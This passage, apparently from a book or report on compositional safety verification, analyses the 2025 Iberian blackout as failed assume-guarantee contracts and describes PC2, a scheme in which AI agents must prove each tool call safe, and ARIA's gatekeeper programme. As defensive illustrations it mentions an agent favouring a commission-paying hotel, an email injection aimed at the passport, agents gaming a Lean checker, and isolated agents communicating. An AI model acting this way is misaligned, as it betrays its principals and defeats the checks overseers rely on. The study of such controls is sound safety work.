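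Half an hour beforehand, power and voltage began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France followed their common protocol by reconnecting transmission lines, reducing exports from Spain to France, and setting a direct-current link between the two countries to carry constant power. This stopped the oscillations, but the lines now carried less power, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had been low during the oscillations.

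At 12:32, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt (kV) main network was still below 420 kV. Over the next minute, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at a power factor of 0.98, the plants would then have absorbed about 100 megavars (MVAr) less reactive power. Smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW, and the net load on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels switched off.

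The rest took less than half a minute:

- 12:32:57: an overvoltage relay, a switch that disconnects equipment when the voltage is too high, cut off a transformer near Granada. The plants behind it had been supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr.
- 12:33:16: plants near Badajoz that had been supplying 727 MW disconnected.
- 12:33:17 to 12:33:18: wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, with a loss of 928 MW.
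- 12:33:19: Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic systems disconnected customers to save the grid, but failed.
- 12:33:21: the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.
- 12:33:24: the direct-current link to France stopped carrying power, and the Iberian grid collapsed.

Each disconnection removed reactive power absorption, which raised the voltage at other plants and caused more of them to disconnect. This feedback has a gain, as in the contracts for x₁ and x₂. If each 100 MVAr of lost absorption tripped plants that had been absorbing another 50, the 165 MVAr lost near Granada would grow to a total loss of 330 and the process would stop. If those plants had been absorbing 100 or more, the disconnections would continue until no plants were left.

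The gain also changes with the state of the grid. When voltages are far below the relays' thresholds, losing one plant trips no others and the gain is zero. The steps operators took to damp the oscillations raised voltages toward the thresholds, so a gain measured that morning could have been far too low by 12:32.

### Which contracts failed

A set of contracts can fail because a component breaks its contract, because an assumption is false, or because the contracts leave out an interaction. Most of the main steps in the blackout fit one of these descriptions:

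| Step | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| A plant's controls started the first oscillation | Broken contract |
| Operators stopped the oscillations and raised the voltage | Missing interaction |
| Renewable plants cut their output and absorbed less reactive power | Missing interaction |
| Some conventional power stations provided too little voltage control | Broken contract, and a contract that required too little |
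| The Granada transformer disconnected | False assumption |
| Plants disconnected near Badajoz and in other provinces | Partly broken contracts, but most causes are unknown |
| Disconnecting customers raised the voltage further | Missing interaction |

Bialek attributes the first oscillation to a control malfunction at an unnamed solar plant. The operators who responded followed their protocol, and the voltage stayed within its permitted range. The protocol dealt with oscillations and did not require operators to preserve a margin for later voltage rises.

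The renewable plants that reduced their output also followed the rules. Some had no limit on how fast they could change their output. The rules prescribed a fixed power factor, so the grid relied on conventional power stations for voltage control. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that several did not meet the Spanish requirement to deliver the required reactive power at least 75% of the time. But the rules did not specify how quickly a power station had to react, so even full compliance would not have guaranteed a fast enough response. ENTSO-E's panel did not assess legal liability, and some power stations may have had exemptions.

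Spain allowed the main network to reach 435 kV, and generators had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. An overvoltage contract check that compared these limits would pass, though with no margin for plants with the 435 kV limit. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that a relay near Granada nevertheless disconnected plants when the main network was at 417.9 kV. The relay measured voltage on the 220 kV side of the transformer connecting the plants' network to the main one. The operators had wrongly assumed that plants would stay connected as long as the main network was within its limits.

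A relay that disconnects a transformer early protects the transformer, and its owner may lose only a little income. But the disconnection also removes reactive power absorption from the grid when it is needed most. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections did not comply with the requirements. Some relays had thresholds below the required level, and some acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief voltage spike to pass.

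Load shedding, the automatic disconnection of customers, is an even clearer case of a protective action that made things worse. When generation is lost, the grid's frequency falls, and load shedding restores the balance by reducing demand. It worked as designed in both countries. But disconnecting customers also reduced the load on the transmission lines and removed equipment that absorbs reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

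Operators had also checked the system as a whole. Digital Substation, a trade publication, writes that it was "N-1 secure" that morning, meaning that it should have survived the loss of any single element. Conventional N-1 checks calculate the steady state after a loss, but do not include the thresholds of overvoltage relays inside power plants. Checking the whole system therefore doesn't help if the model omits the same interaction as the contracts.

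### Accidents in which every component works

An interaction is emergent here if it makes a system violate its specification even though every component satisfies its contract and every stated assumption is true. A complete proof that the contracts imply the overall specification rules out such interactions within the model. They can therefore occur only if that proof is missing or the model omits a way that components affect one another. The bug between two clusters of the Core i7 was a case of a missing proof. The load shedding in Spain was a case of an incomplete model, because a contract covered frequency but not voltage. The relays with incorrect settings violated their contracts, so their failure was not emergent.

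Two well-known theories hold that interactions of this kind are a main cause of accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed one of them in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run it. Complex interactions let small failures combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand at the time, and tight coupling makes the effects spread too fast for anyone to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add interactions. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

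Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and that reliable components do not ensure it. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the landing legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded, and the software registered it as a touchdown and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as their designers intended. Unlike Perrow, Leveson believes engineers can prevent such accidents. She argues that they should treat safety as a control problem, identify the constraints the whole system has to obey, and make sure that designers, operators and regulators enforce them.

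Assume-guarantee reasoning could have exposed the problem with the lander. The software assumed that the sensors would signal only after touchdown, and checking that assumption against a contract for the legs would have failed. But the check would have been possible only if an engineer had written down the assumption and the contract for the legs had mentioned the signal. Leveson's methods aim to find such omissions, whereas a proof checker can only check the contracts it is given.

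The blackout partly supports Perrow's argument, because relays and load shedding are safety measures and both contributed to the collapse. The collapse also happened too quickly for people to intervene. Available shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. According to ENTSO-E, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32.

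Some evidence suggests that the interaction could have been foreseen. Bialek writes that the voltage rise was not unexpected, and Portugal already required its renewable plants to help control voltage. Albustami and Taha point out that engineers already knew about each mechanism, although changes in the grid had made dangerous combinations more likely. Experts could therefore have written better contracts, but they would have needed to see which of the many known effects mattered together.

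### Richer contracts and joint checks

Once engineers know about an interaction, they can add it to the contracts. A plant's contract might limit how fast its reactive power may change and guarantee that it stays connected for a given time at a given voltage, measured where the plant joins the grid. Several of the panel's recommendations amount to such revisions, including aligning relay settings with the needs of the grid, smoothing rapid changes in output, and keeping the main network between 380 and 420 kV.

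Other recommendations weaken the coupling itself. Renewable plants that adjust their reactive power to the voltage absorb more when the voltage rises, just as the heater turns down when the room warms. Shunt reactors that connect automatically have the same effect. The contracts can then stay simple, but someone has to pay for new equipment or settings.

Such contracts depend on time as well as voltage. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) proposes a "trip certificate" for relays that act only after a delay. The certificate requires that whenever the voltage exceeds the relay's threshold, it falls below a lower reset level before the delay ends. If this always happens, the relay never disconnects the plant. The proof can therefore allow short voltage spikes, but it needs a model of how the voltage changes from moment to moment.

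The alternative is to check the tightly coupled parts together, which Tan and colleagues suggest doing when a negotiation fails. Albustami and Taha do this for overvoltage. For each possible next event, such as the loss of a plant, their program calculates the voltage at every relay over the time in which the relay could react. If a relay would disconnect its plant, the program predicts which other plants would then disconnect and looks for a fast change in reactive power that would prevent it.

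Albustami and Taha tested the program on four standard models and on a grid with 2,000 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect. It flagged every event that caused a second disconnection within the relays' reaction time, and no plant it classified as safe disconnected within that time. The program only solves linear equations for each event, while a conventional dynamic assessment runs a full nonlinear simulation. The linear equations are an approximation, though, and Albustami and Taha tested them against simulations instead of proving a limit on their error. The tests are strong evidence, but they don't provide the sound bound that Dalrymple and colleagues want.

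A joint check loses some of the computational savings from checking components separately, because it has to include every component that takes part in the feedback. If the voltage is high everywhere, that may be most of the grid. For the sum-of-squares method, combining ten components with three variables each increases the matrix from 10 rows to 496.

Neither remedy covers an interaction that nobody has thought of. A conservative model that allows any plant to disconnect at any moment can help, because a proof based on it does not depend on knowing why a plant disconnects. But the model also allows every plant to disconnect, which no grid can survive, so a checker using it would reject every action. Operators therefore limit how many losses they consider. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single losses, 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. Even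 a check of all groups of three would not necessarily have covered the Iberian cascade, in which many plants disconnected from a common cause.

### The costs when components react to one another

Checking a single component takes little computation if it has only a few variables. Published examples such as the ring of rooms are still much simpler than a national grid. Without run times measured both with and without splitting, nobody can say how much computation splitting saves on a network of a given size.

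Once the gains are known, testing whether the contracts fit together is a routine calculation, even for thousands of components. Under tight coupling, the limits become too loose to prove anything or disappear, so the checker has to reject the action or analyse several components together.

A power grid is harder to decompose well than a processor because the strength of the coupling depends on operating conditions. Two regions that hardly affect each other in the morning may need to be checked together at noon. Software can negotiate the contracts, but somebody has to decide which variables they cover, and the blackout showed how easily people can choose the wrong ones. If an AI system had proposed the operators' measures against the oscillations, it could have supplied a correct certificate that the oscillations would stop and the voltage would stay in its permitted range, since both happened.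 The safety specification would have blocked the measures only if it had also required enough margin for the next disturbance.

Gathering evidence for the assumptions takes the most effort. A proof about overvoltage needs the settings of every relevant relay and the voltage each one measures. Grid operators could not see live data from most solar installations below 1 MW, and the panel had what Gouverneur calls "significant difficulties" getting good data from several Spanish companies. The operators who dealt with the oscillations had half an hour, but after almost eleven months the panel still could not establish why most of the plants had disconnected in the last seconds before the grid lost synchronism.

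## AI agents that must prove each tool call safe

An AI agent acts through tools, which are programs that send emails, make payments or book hotels at its request. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which the agent must attach a proof to every request, and a small checker lets the tool run only if the proof is correct. Each proof is an action certificate for a single action. The paper also builds its world model from reusable parts and states when the parts fit together.

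The idea extends proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. In proof-carrying code, an untrusted program comes with a proof that it is safe, and the computer receiving it checks the proof before running the program. In the new system, PC2 for short, a "contract" is the whole agreement between two parties, and the counterparts of assume-guarantee contracts are called capability modules.

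### A trip for €2,000

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency runs its agent for its own profit, and the family cannot inspect it. Both sides sign an agreement with three rules that must hold at every moment:

- spending commitments, including fees, total at most €2,000;
- the passport goes only to the designated consulate;
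- every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

If x stands for the records of the task, the rules are:

spent(x) ≤ 2,000

disclosed(x) ⊆ {consulate}

rating(x, h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h

No formula defines a good hotel, so the parties in advance choose a language model and a prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. If the agent asks again about the same hotel with the same evidence, it gets the same recorded rating.

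A program called the Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee, which is separate from the travel budget. It runs the agency's agent in a sandbox, where the agent can act only through five tools, which rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and collect the fee. Anyone can host the Airlock, because both parties can verify which software it is running before they sign.

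Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the agreement with a session in which the agency's agent is not entirely honest:

| Request | Deciding fact | Airlock's response |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere for €260 | No rating on record | Refuses |
| Rate Belvedere | No rule at risk | Runs the tool, which returns 5 |
| Rate Belvedere again | No rule at risk | Runs the tool, which returns the same 5 |
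| Rate Hotel Aurora | No rule at risk | Runs the tool, which returns 8 |
| Book Aurora for €900 | Rating of 8, total of €900 | Runs the tool |
| Send the passport to an address from an email | Address not approved | Refuses |
| Collect the fee | Visa still pending | Refuses |
| Collect the fee after the visa arrives | Trip and visa complete | Pays €300 |

The agent wanted the Belvedere because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The email was an attack disguised as a message from the visa office. The Airlock detected neither the conflict of interest nor the attack, and it didn't have to, because the agent could not prove that either request followed the rules.

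### The statement the agent has to prove

Every tool has a model D, which lists the states that may occur while the tool runs, including changes that other people cause in the meantime. Let C be the rules and v what the agent can see. From these, the Airlock writes the statement that the agent has to prove:

for every state s that satisfies C and looks like v to the agent,

- D allows at least one state s′ from s, and
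- every state s′ that D allows from s satisfies C.

In one possible s′, the Belvedere is on the list of bookings without a rating of at least 7. C is false in that state, so the statement is false and a sound checker will reject any proof of it. The agent has to get a rating of at least 7 for the Belvedere or choose another hotel. For the Aurora, the proof only has to cover the case where the booking is recorded and the case where it is not. In both cases, the total is at most €900 and the hotel's rating is 8.

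D must allow at least one state. If it allowed none, no allowed state could break a rule, so every rule would hold trivially, just as contradictory guarantees made proofs trivial in the flight control system.

The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, because an agent that wrote its own could change the notation so that the statement looked right but meant only "true". Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents used this trick to exploit a submission system for Lean, the proof assistant that PC2 also uses. The Airlock also rejects proofs that rest on unproved assumptions, so an agent cannot prove a call safe by assuming "false".

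While the agent looks for a proof and the Airlock checks it, mail may arrive and prices may change. A request can therefore specify how long it should remain valid, counted in rounds of the Airlock's control program. The proof must then cover every state that could arise in that time. A longer period gives the agent more time but makes the statement harder to prove.

A fixed policy, such as a limit of €600 a night, could also protect the budget by keeping three nights within €1,800. But it would block a first night at €900 followed by two at €500, which together cost only €1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their statement is the most permissive safe test, given the tool models and what the agent can see. PC2 can still block a safe action if a model is too conservative or the agent cannot find the proof.

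### Keeping a way to stop

Each call may assume that C holds when it starts and must guarantee that C holds throughout. C is therefore an inductive invariant, like the one for the bill-paying assistant. All calls share the same assumption and guarantee, so they can follow one another in any order, unlike the steps of a spacecraft schedule, which each had their own starting condition. The agent can change its plan after every result and never has to prove the whole plan safe.

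This works only if the system can stop safely from every state that C allows. Between calls, the Airlock's control program waits, corrects a problem or ends the agreement. Before the agreement starts, someone has to prove that this program can always keep C true.

One of the paper's examples is an agent that runs jobs on rented computers within a budget. Suppose the budget is €1,000, the jobs cost up to €2 a minute, and stopping them takes up to ten minutes. The rule must then keep €20 in reserve, so that the bill plus €20 is at most €1,000. If the rule only limited the bill to €1,000, the bill could reach €999, and the control program could not stop the jobs in time. To start more jobs that would raise the cost to €5 a minute, the agent would need a reserve of €50.

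Ciliberto and colleagues see an advantage in the parties only having to state what must hold, whereas someone writing a driving policy has to work out every situation in which an action could lead to a crash. Requiring a safe way to stop brings back part of that work. A car travelling at 20 metres a second, 10 metres from a wall, hasn't crashed yet, but nothing can prevent the crash. The rule must therefore require enough distance to brake, which is 40 metres if the car slows by 5 metres per second every second. Analysing braking alone is still much easier than analysing everything a driver might do.

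The rules do not guarantee that the trip succeeds. After the €900 booking, the agent could commit the remaining €1,100 to the second night, which would satisfy all three rules but leave no money for the third night. The Airlock would return the €300 fee to the family after 30 days, but none of the rules would recover the €2,000.

### Capability modules

The proof that spending stays within budget is about the Airlock's records, so it protects the family's money only if those records match what merchants can really charge. Engineers could establish this separately for every agreement, but they would repeat much of the work and could overlook something each time. A capability module packages that work for one kind of service so that many agreements can use it.

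A module has five parts, written M = (W, Σ, ρ, T, idle):

| Part | Payment module | Booking module |
|---|---|---|
| World, W | The payment service and every instruction sent to it | The booking service and every response it has issued |
| Records, Σ | A register of instructions | A log of responses |
| Correspondence, ρ | Every instruction sent is in the register | Every response in the log is genuine and of a permitted kind |
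| Tools, T | Register an instruction, then send it | Send a request, then authenticate and log the response |
| Idle tool | The register stays the same, but earlier instructions may still lead to charges | The log stays the same, but the service may change |

The idle tool only waits. It exists to describe what may happen to the module while none of its other tools is running, so that other modules' proofs can account for this.

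Each module needs two proofs about its tools, including the idle tool. *Coverage* means the model D allows everything that can happen to the records while the tool runs. *Fidelity* means that if the records match the world when the tool starts, they still match it throughout the run.

The payment module registers each instruction *before* sending it, because a merchant may charge the account as soon as the provider receives the instruction. For each instruction, let r be the spending limit in the register, u the limit the provider has issued and a the amount merchants have charged. The records match the world if

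a ≤ u ≤ r.

Adding this up over all instructions shows that total charges are at most the register's total, which the rules keep within €2,000. If the module recorded only receipts, the total would still be zero after the agent had authorised €900 that no merchant had yet charged. The agent could then authorise another €2,000, and the family could pay €2,900.

Some modules need a guarantee about how the service behaves between calls. For example, a mail service must keep every message until the agent's tool has acknowledged it. Otherwise, a message could still be waiting even though the mailbox is empty.

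### Separate variables can have connected effects

When the agent books a hotel, the booking tool runs while the payment module waits. Ciliberto and colleagues write this combined operation as book ⊗ idle. In the model of this operation, the booking records can change as the booking tool allows, and the payment records can change as the payment module's idle tool allows.

Suppose the Aurora charges €870 of its €900 during the agent's call to book a hotel for the second night. This doesn't invalidate the payment module's proof. The idle tool allows late charges, and 870 ≤ 900 ≤ 900, so the register still matches the world.

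Suppose the booking website has stored the family's card details and takes a €50 deposit whenever it confirms a room. The booking log and the payment register are separate variables, and the booking tool never touches the register. Its call still produces a charge without a registered instruction, which the payment module's idle tool does not allow. Each module's proof was correct when the module ran alone, but together they can exceed the budget. Load shedding in Spain had the same kind of side effect.

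The modules' proofs remain valid in combination only if a compatibility condition holds. Let U be a tool of one module and V a tool of another. Write E[U] for everything that can really happen to the first module's world and records while U runs, and E[V] and E[U ⊗ V] for the same with V and with both. With i for the inputs, w and s for the world and records at the start, and w′ and s′ for them at any later moment of the run, the condition is:

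E[U ⊗ V](i, w, s, w′, s′) ⟹ E[U](i₁, w₁, s₁, w₁′, s₁′) and E[V](i₂, w₂, s₂, w₂′, s₂′)

Whatever happens to each module during the combined run must also be possible when its own tool runs alone. If one tool finishes early, its description must also cover the time it spends waiting for the other. The late charge satisfies the condition, but the deposit violates it.

The paper's Theorem 6 says what follows for n modules. Suppose every tool in the agreement, including the control program, is a combination of the modules' tools, and every combination satisfies the condition. Write Covₖ and Fidₖ for coverage and fidelity of all the tools in module k, and Cov and Fid for the same properties of the combined tools. Then:

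Cov₁ and Cov₂ and … and Covₙ ⟹ Cov

Fid₁ and Fid₂ and … and Fidₙ ⟹ Fid

The proof starts from the compatibility condition, which ensures that any change during a combined run is, for each module, a change that its own tool could cause. Because that tool is covered, its model allows the change. This is true of every module, so the combined model allows the whole change. The same argument works for fidelity.

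The proof is short because the difficult part is in the compatibility condition, which concerns what services can actually do. The theorem provides no method for finding that out. A proof checker can confirm that two models fit together, but it cannot determine whether a website has stored a card number. Checking that the modules fit together therefore also requires gathering evidence about the real services.

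The theorem also doesn't cover a control program that must combine information from several modules. If releasing a payment depends on both a booking and a deadline, for example, someone may have to prove the control program correct for the whole system.

### Rely conditions and the frame rule

Ciliberto and colleagues relate their compatibility condition to Cliff Jones's rely-guarantee reasoning. While a module waits, it relies on being affected only in ways its idle tool allows. In return, each of its own tools must affect other modules only in ways their idle tools allow.

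It is also useful to compare the condition with separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000 for programs that manipulate computer memory. Separation logic has a frame rule:

if {P} c {Q}, then {P ∗ R} c {Q ∗ R}

Here {P} c {Q} means that if P is true beforehand, the program c runs without a memory error, and Q is true if it finishes. P ∗ R means that memory consists of two parts that do not overlap, with P true of one and R true of the other. For example, if a program changes the number in cell x from 1 to 2, and cell y contains a 5, the frame rule implies that y still contains a 5 afterwards. Nobody has to examine the program again for each new fact R about the rest of memory. (R must not mention any variable that c changes.)

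The frame rule is sound because {P} c {Q} holds only if c touches no memory except what P describes and what c itself allocates. Facts about separate memory therefore stay true when c runs.

A memory cell keeps its value until a program changes it, but a hotel can cancel a booking on its own, and a website can charge a card when no tool asked it to. Proofs about such services can assume only that everything outside a call changes in ways the idle tools allow, not that it stays the same. PC2 requires someone to establish the absence of interference for every combination of tools, whereas in separation logic it follows from how the proofs are written.

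### A record that becomes false without changing

An agreement may also need records that connect several modules. Ciliberto and colleagues call such an addition an extension. Their example is a register of completed purchases, in which each entry links an order to its booking confirmation and payment.

The existing booking and payment tools never write to this register, but its entries can still become false while those tools run. If the hotel cancels the booking, an entry meaning that the hotel issued a confirmation remains true, but an entry meaning that the hotel is holding the room becomes false, even though its text is unchanged. Anyone who adds a record therefore has to check that the existing tools keep it true, including tools that only wait.

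The parties can choose a meaning between these two. A confirmation might commit the hotel to holding the room until a stated expiry time, after which the entry shows only that the hotel once confirmed it. The agency's agent then has to prove that the confirmation will still be valid when payment of its fee begins, and an old clock reading is not enough to prove this.

No proof can establish which condition the family meant for the agency's €300 fee. If the fee is due once the hotel has issued its confirmations, the agency gets the money even if the hotel has since cancelled. If it is due only while the hotel is holding the rooms, the agency bears the risk of a cancellation before it collects.

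### Why the agent has to be isolated

If the agent knows the card number and can reach the internet directly, a conservative model would have to assume that it might make any charge at any moment, even while the control program is waiting. No call could then be proved safe. If the model left these charges out, the proofs would succeed but would not protect the family's money.

PC2 assumes that the agent can affect the outside world and the records only through requests that the Airlock runs. The agent can give a tool input only when the tool starts, and the tool's run must not depend on what the agent computes while the tool is running.

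If this holds, everything that can happen while a tool runs with the agent present could also happen with the agent absent:

E[tool, with agent α] ⟹ E[tool, without any agent], for every agent α.

Engineers can establish coverage and fidelity once, without considering any agent, and the results apply to honest, careless and hostile agents. The agency can replace its language model without redoing the proofs about payments. If the care-home robot's model were replaced, its probabilities would have to be measured again.

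Isolation is a demanding assumption. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR.

The agent's language model may also run on another company's computers. That company then receives everything the agent reads, even if every tool call has a correct proof. The passport is not exposed this way because its contents never reach the agent. If the agent has to read a document, the parties must either let the company see it or run the model somewhere more private.

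Isolation restricts only the agent, so it doesn't stop a merchant from overcharging or someone else from using a stolen card. To prevent that, the Airlock has to hold the only credentials for the account, and the payment service has to refuse instructions from anyone else.

### What is proved and what is assumed

Ciliberto and colleagues prove four main results, all of which depend on stated assumptions:

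- the rules hold from the start of the agreement to its end, whatever the agent requests;
- the agency's fee is paid only if the agreed goal has been reached, and the family cannot then block the payment;
- if the agreement has a deadline, payment or termination begins by then;
- proofs about compatible modules remain valid when the modules are combined.

The paper's code repository contains a Lean formalisation of PC2, with definitions and machine-checked proofs, and indicates which results in the paper they correspond to. The paper itself describes this work in only three sentences and does not list the theorems covered.

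Some of the assumptions concern the Airlock itself. The proof checker has to be sound, the software has to run as written, and the sandbox has to isolate the agent. Others concern outside services:

- the payment service never lets charges exceed an instruction's limit and accepts no charge without an instruction;
- the booking service returns only the permitted kinds of response;
- hotels hold confirmed rooms until the stated time.

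Authentication shows that a confirmation came from the booking service, but it does not establish the last of these, because the hotel can still give the room away.

The parties are also responsible for writing rules that express what they want. In the published formula, the goal is a booking for each of the three nights and a granted visa. It does not restrict where the hotels are, so hotels in three different countries would satisfy it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI "formalizer agents" to draft the rules, explain them in ordinary language and look for useless outcomes that the rules allow. The hotel ratings are another weak point, since a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from the language model.

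For each assumption, the parties can record a proof, name someone responsible, act to reduce the risk, or accept it. This makes it easier to see what the agreement depends on. If a payment service changes its access policy, for instance, the parties can trace which proofs that affects. Naming someone responsible determines who answers for a failure, but it is not evidence that the failure won't happen.

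### No measurements yet

The paper reports no experiments. The travel session is an illustration, and its proofs are only sketches. Nobody has yet measured how often an agent finds the proofs it needs, how long that takes, or how many requests expire before it finds them. Ciliberto and colleagues say an evaluation should measure these, along with checking time, the reuse of module proofs, and the effort of writing the agreement. They add that it must count completed tasks as well as violations, because a system that refused every request would commit no violations.

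Finding proofs could be the main obstacle. No algorithm can decide every statement that the rules and tool models can express, and even when a statement is provable, the request may expire before a proof is found. Ciliberto and colleagues expect standard modules and templates to reduce many requests to simple arithmetic or a short list of cases. This is plausible for the travel agreement, where most proofs compare a few numbers or check a name against a list. Proofs would be much harder to find for an agreement about software quality.

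The paper covers one agent under one agreement and leaves the case of several agents sharing resources to a second paper. Even two agreements can conflict. If a family has €3,000 in its account and signs two agreements with budgets of €2,000 each, the two agents can overdraw the account without either breaking its rules. An agent on the open internet interacts with many other agents without information about their agreements.

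### Costs before and after signing

Most of the checking in PC2 happens before the agent starts. Engineers prove each module's coverage and fidelity once, and the paper's proofs for simple payment and booking modules take only a few lines each. Those proofs assume conditions such as "the tool registers every instruction before sending it", so someone still has to verify that the real software meets them. Once signing is done, the Airlock checks only one proof per call, and it uses existing models to write the statement to be proved.

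Fitting modules together takes more work as their number grows. Ten modules with five tools each, not counting the idle tools, have 50 tools in total, and each tool could affect any of the nine other modules. That makes 450 possible interactions to rule out or allow for, and an eleventh module with five tools would add another 100. Many will be easy to dismiss, but the stored card number shows that a person has to think of the right question. Effects that involve three or more modules add to the total.

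People and the agent share the work of finding a decomposition. People choose the modules, write the rules and design the control program, while the agent finds the proof for each call. A poor proof only wastes the agent's time, but a poor rule can lose the family its money, and the checker will not detect the flaw.

Evidence about the services is the hardest part to reuse. The family's agreement may depend on a single payment company, whose customers can share the cost of inspecting it. But the agent can choose from thousands of hotels, and the assumption that a hotel will hold a confirmed room needs separate evidence for each one. A booking company could take responsibility for all its hotels and compensate the family if one fails to hold a room, but the family would still be without that room for the night.

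## Certifying actions in open-ended environments

The travel agency's agent dealt with a few services under one agreement, and a sandbox kept it away from everything else. An AI system managing a national supply chain or the response to an epidemic would affect millions of people through channels that nobody has listed. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding agency for ambitious research, has a programme that attempts to model such environments formally. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page.

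### The gatekeeper plan

David Dalrymple, one of the two lead authors of the 2024 position paper on guaranteed safe AI, designed the programme. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed to place a "gatekeeper" between a capable AI system and the world, which would let the system act only within agreed limits. Existing AI models would do three kinds of work to build it:

- help experts write a world model and a safety specification;
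- search for proofs that a controller meets the specification with at least a given probability;
- train the controller so that its behaviour is easy to verify.

A formally verified proof checker would then check the proofs. If the main controller's proof failed, a backup controller would take over. The backup would do the job less well but stay safe in more situations.

Dalrymple wanted proofs because testers can try only a finite number of prompts, and users can combine calls to an AI model in far more ways than any tester can anticipate. He planned to demonstrate the gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or running clinical trials.

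He also had a political aim. In his simple game-theoretic model, competing countries and companies would find it rational to use frontier AI only inside such safeguards if the research made advanced AI safe to use freely within about 15 years and the safeguarded systems meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

### The change of direction

In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled the selection of a specialist machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. He said in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills. He decided instead to widen the programme's toolkit for modelling and proof, and suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. Power grids,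 water systems and air traffic control now send data over the internet that once travelled on dedicated wires, and a firewall could protect those connections.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million originally meant for machine learning has moved to the toolkit. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI. It will start with cybersecurity, then move to physical systems such as energy and transport. The HACMS helicopter showed that verified software can withstand skilled attackers, but the effort needed to prove software correct has grown steeply with the software's size. Ammann hopes AI will change this.

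The new starting point avoids most of the difficulty of modelling open environments, though ARIA does not present the change as evidence that such modelling is impossible. A firewall's designers decide exactly which data may pass and in what form, so a proof about the firewall needs no model of how people behave. Success would show that software proofs can take much less work with AI, but it would reveal little about whether anyone can certify a plan for an epidemic.

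Ammann proposes neural certificates for physical systems whose parts are too tightly coupled for older methods. A neural certificate can cover such a system without splitting it into parts, and researchers have trained certificates of this kind for drone formations and power systems. The classic hand-written certificate is a Lyapunov function, whose value falls as a system settles down, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Ammann expects checking a neural certificate to take far less work than finding it, though the check still has to cover every state.

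### A common language for models

The theoretical work has continued through the change of direction. Dalrymple thinks a program can compute sound bounds on the probability of harm even for a continuous system, but he doesn't expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. To use them, an engineer has to divide each continuous quantity into a finite number of ranges. Each added quantity then multiplies the number of combinations to check, just as each added component multiplies the number of states. Wider ranges reduce the computation but loosen the bounds.

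He expects AI systems to find proofs that avoid this kind of enumeration. Such proofs would need a good framework for assembling a world model from parts. He considers developing that framework the hard part of the project and the part to work on first.

In a 2024 plan, Dalrymple calls such a framework a meta-ontology. An ontology is a list of the kinds of things in the world and the relations between them, and Dalrymple thinks the world is too complex for anyone to fix that list in advance. A meta-ontology specifies only the general form of the models, such as differential equations, and experts and AI systems fill in the content. Models from different fields must also connect, since a lockdown, for example, changes the demand for electricity, and vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic.

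The framework also has to connect different levels of detail. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of an earlier version of Dalrymple's plan, gives the example of a robot in a room. If the robot is doing a chemistry experiment, the model must include the laws of chemistry to rule out an explosion. Otherwise, it can usually leave out the microscopic level.

ARIA is looking for this framework in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine, whatever they are made of. Ammann calls this a bet. Circuit diagrams, models of chemical reactions and many other notations consist of objects joined according to rules, so one theory might cover them all. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, seven of them closed, which were meant to lead to a single, roughly dissertation-length definition of the new languages.

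In one result from this work, Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general rule for combining certified components. They describe each component as a machine with a state, an output that depends on the state, and an update rule that uses the inputs to compute the next state. A component's certificate consists of a set of safe states and two proofs:

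- if the state is safe and the inputs satisfy the assumption, the next state is safe;
- if the state is safe, the output satisfies the guarantee.

A wiring diagram specifies which outputs feed which inputs, and it needs its own certificate. This certificate must prove that the components' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply every component's assumption and the guarantee for the whole system. If the wiring diagram and all the components have certificates, the combined system is certified. Circular wiring is allowed because an input can affect a component's output only after the next update, as with the one-tick delay wire in the section on processors.

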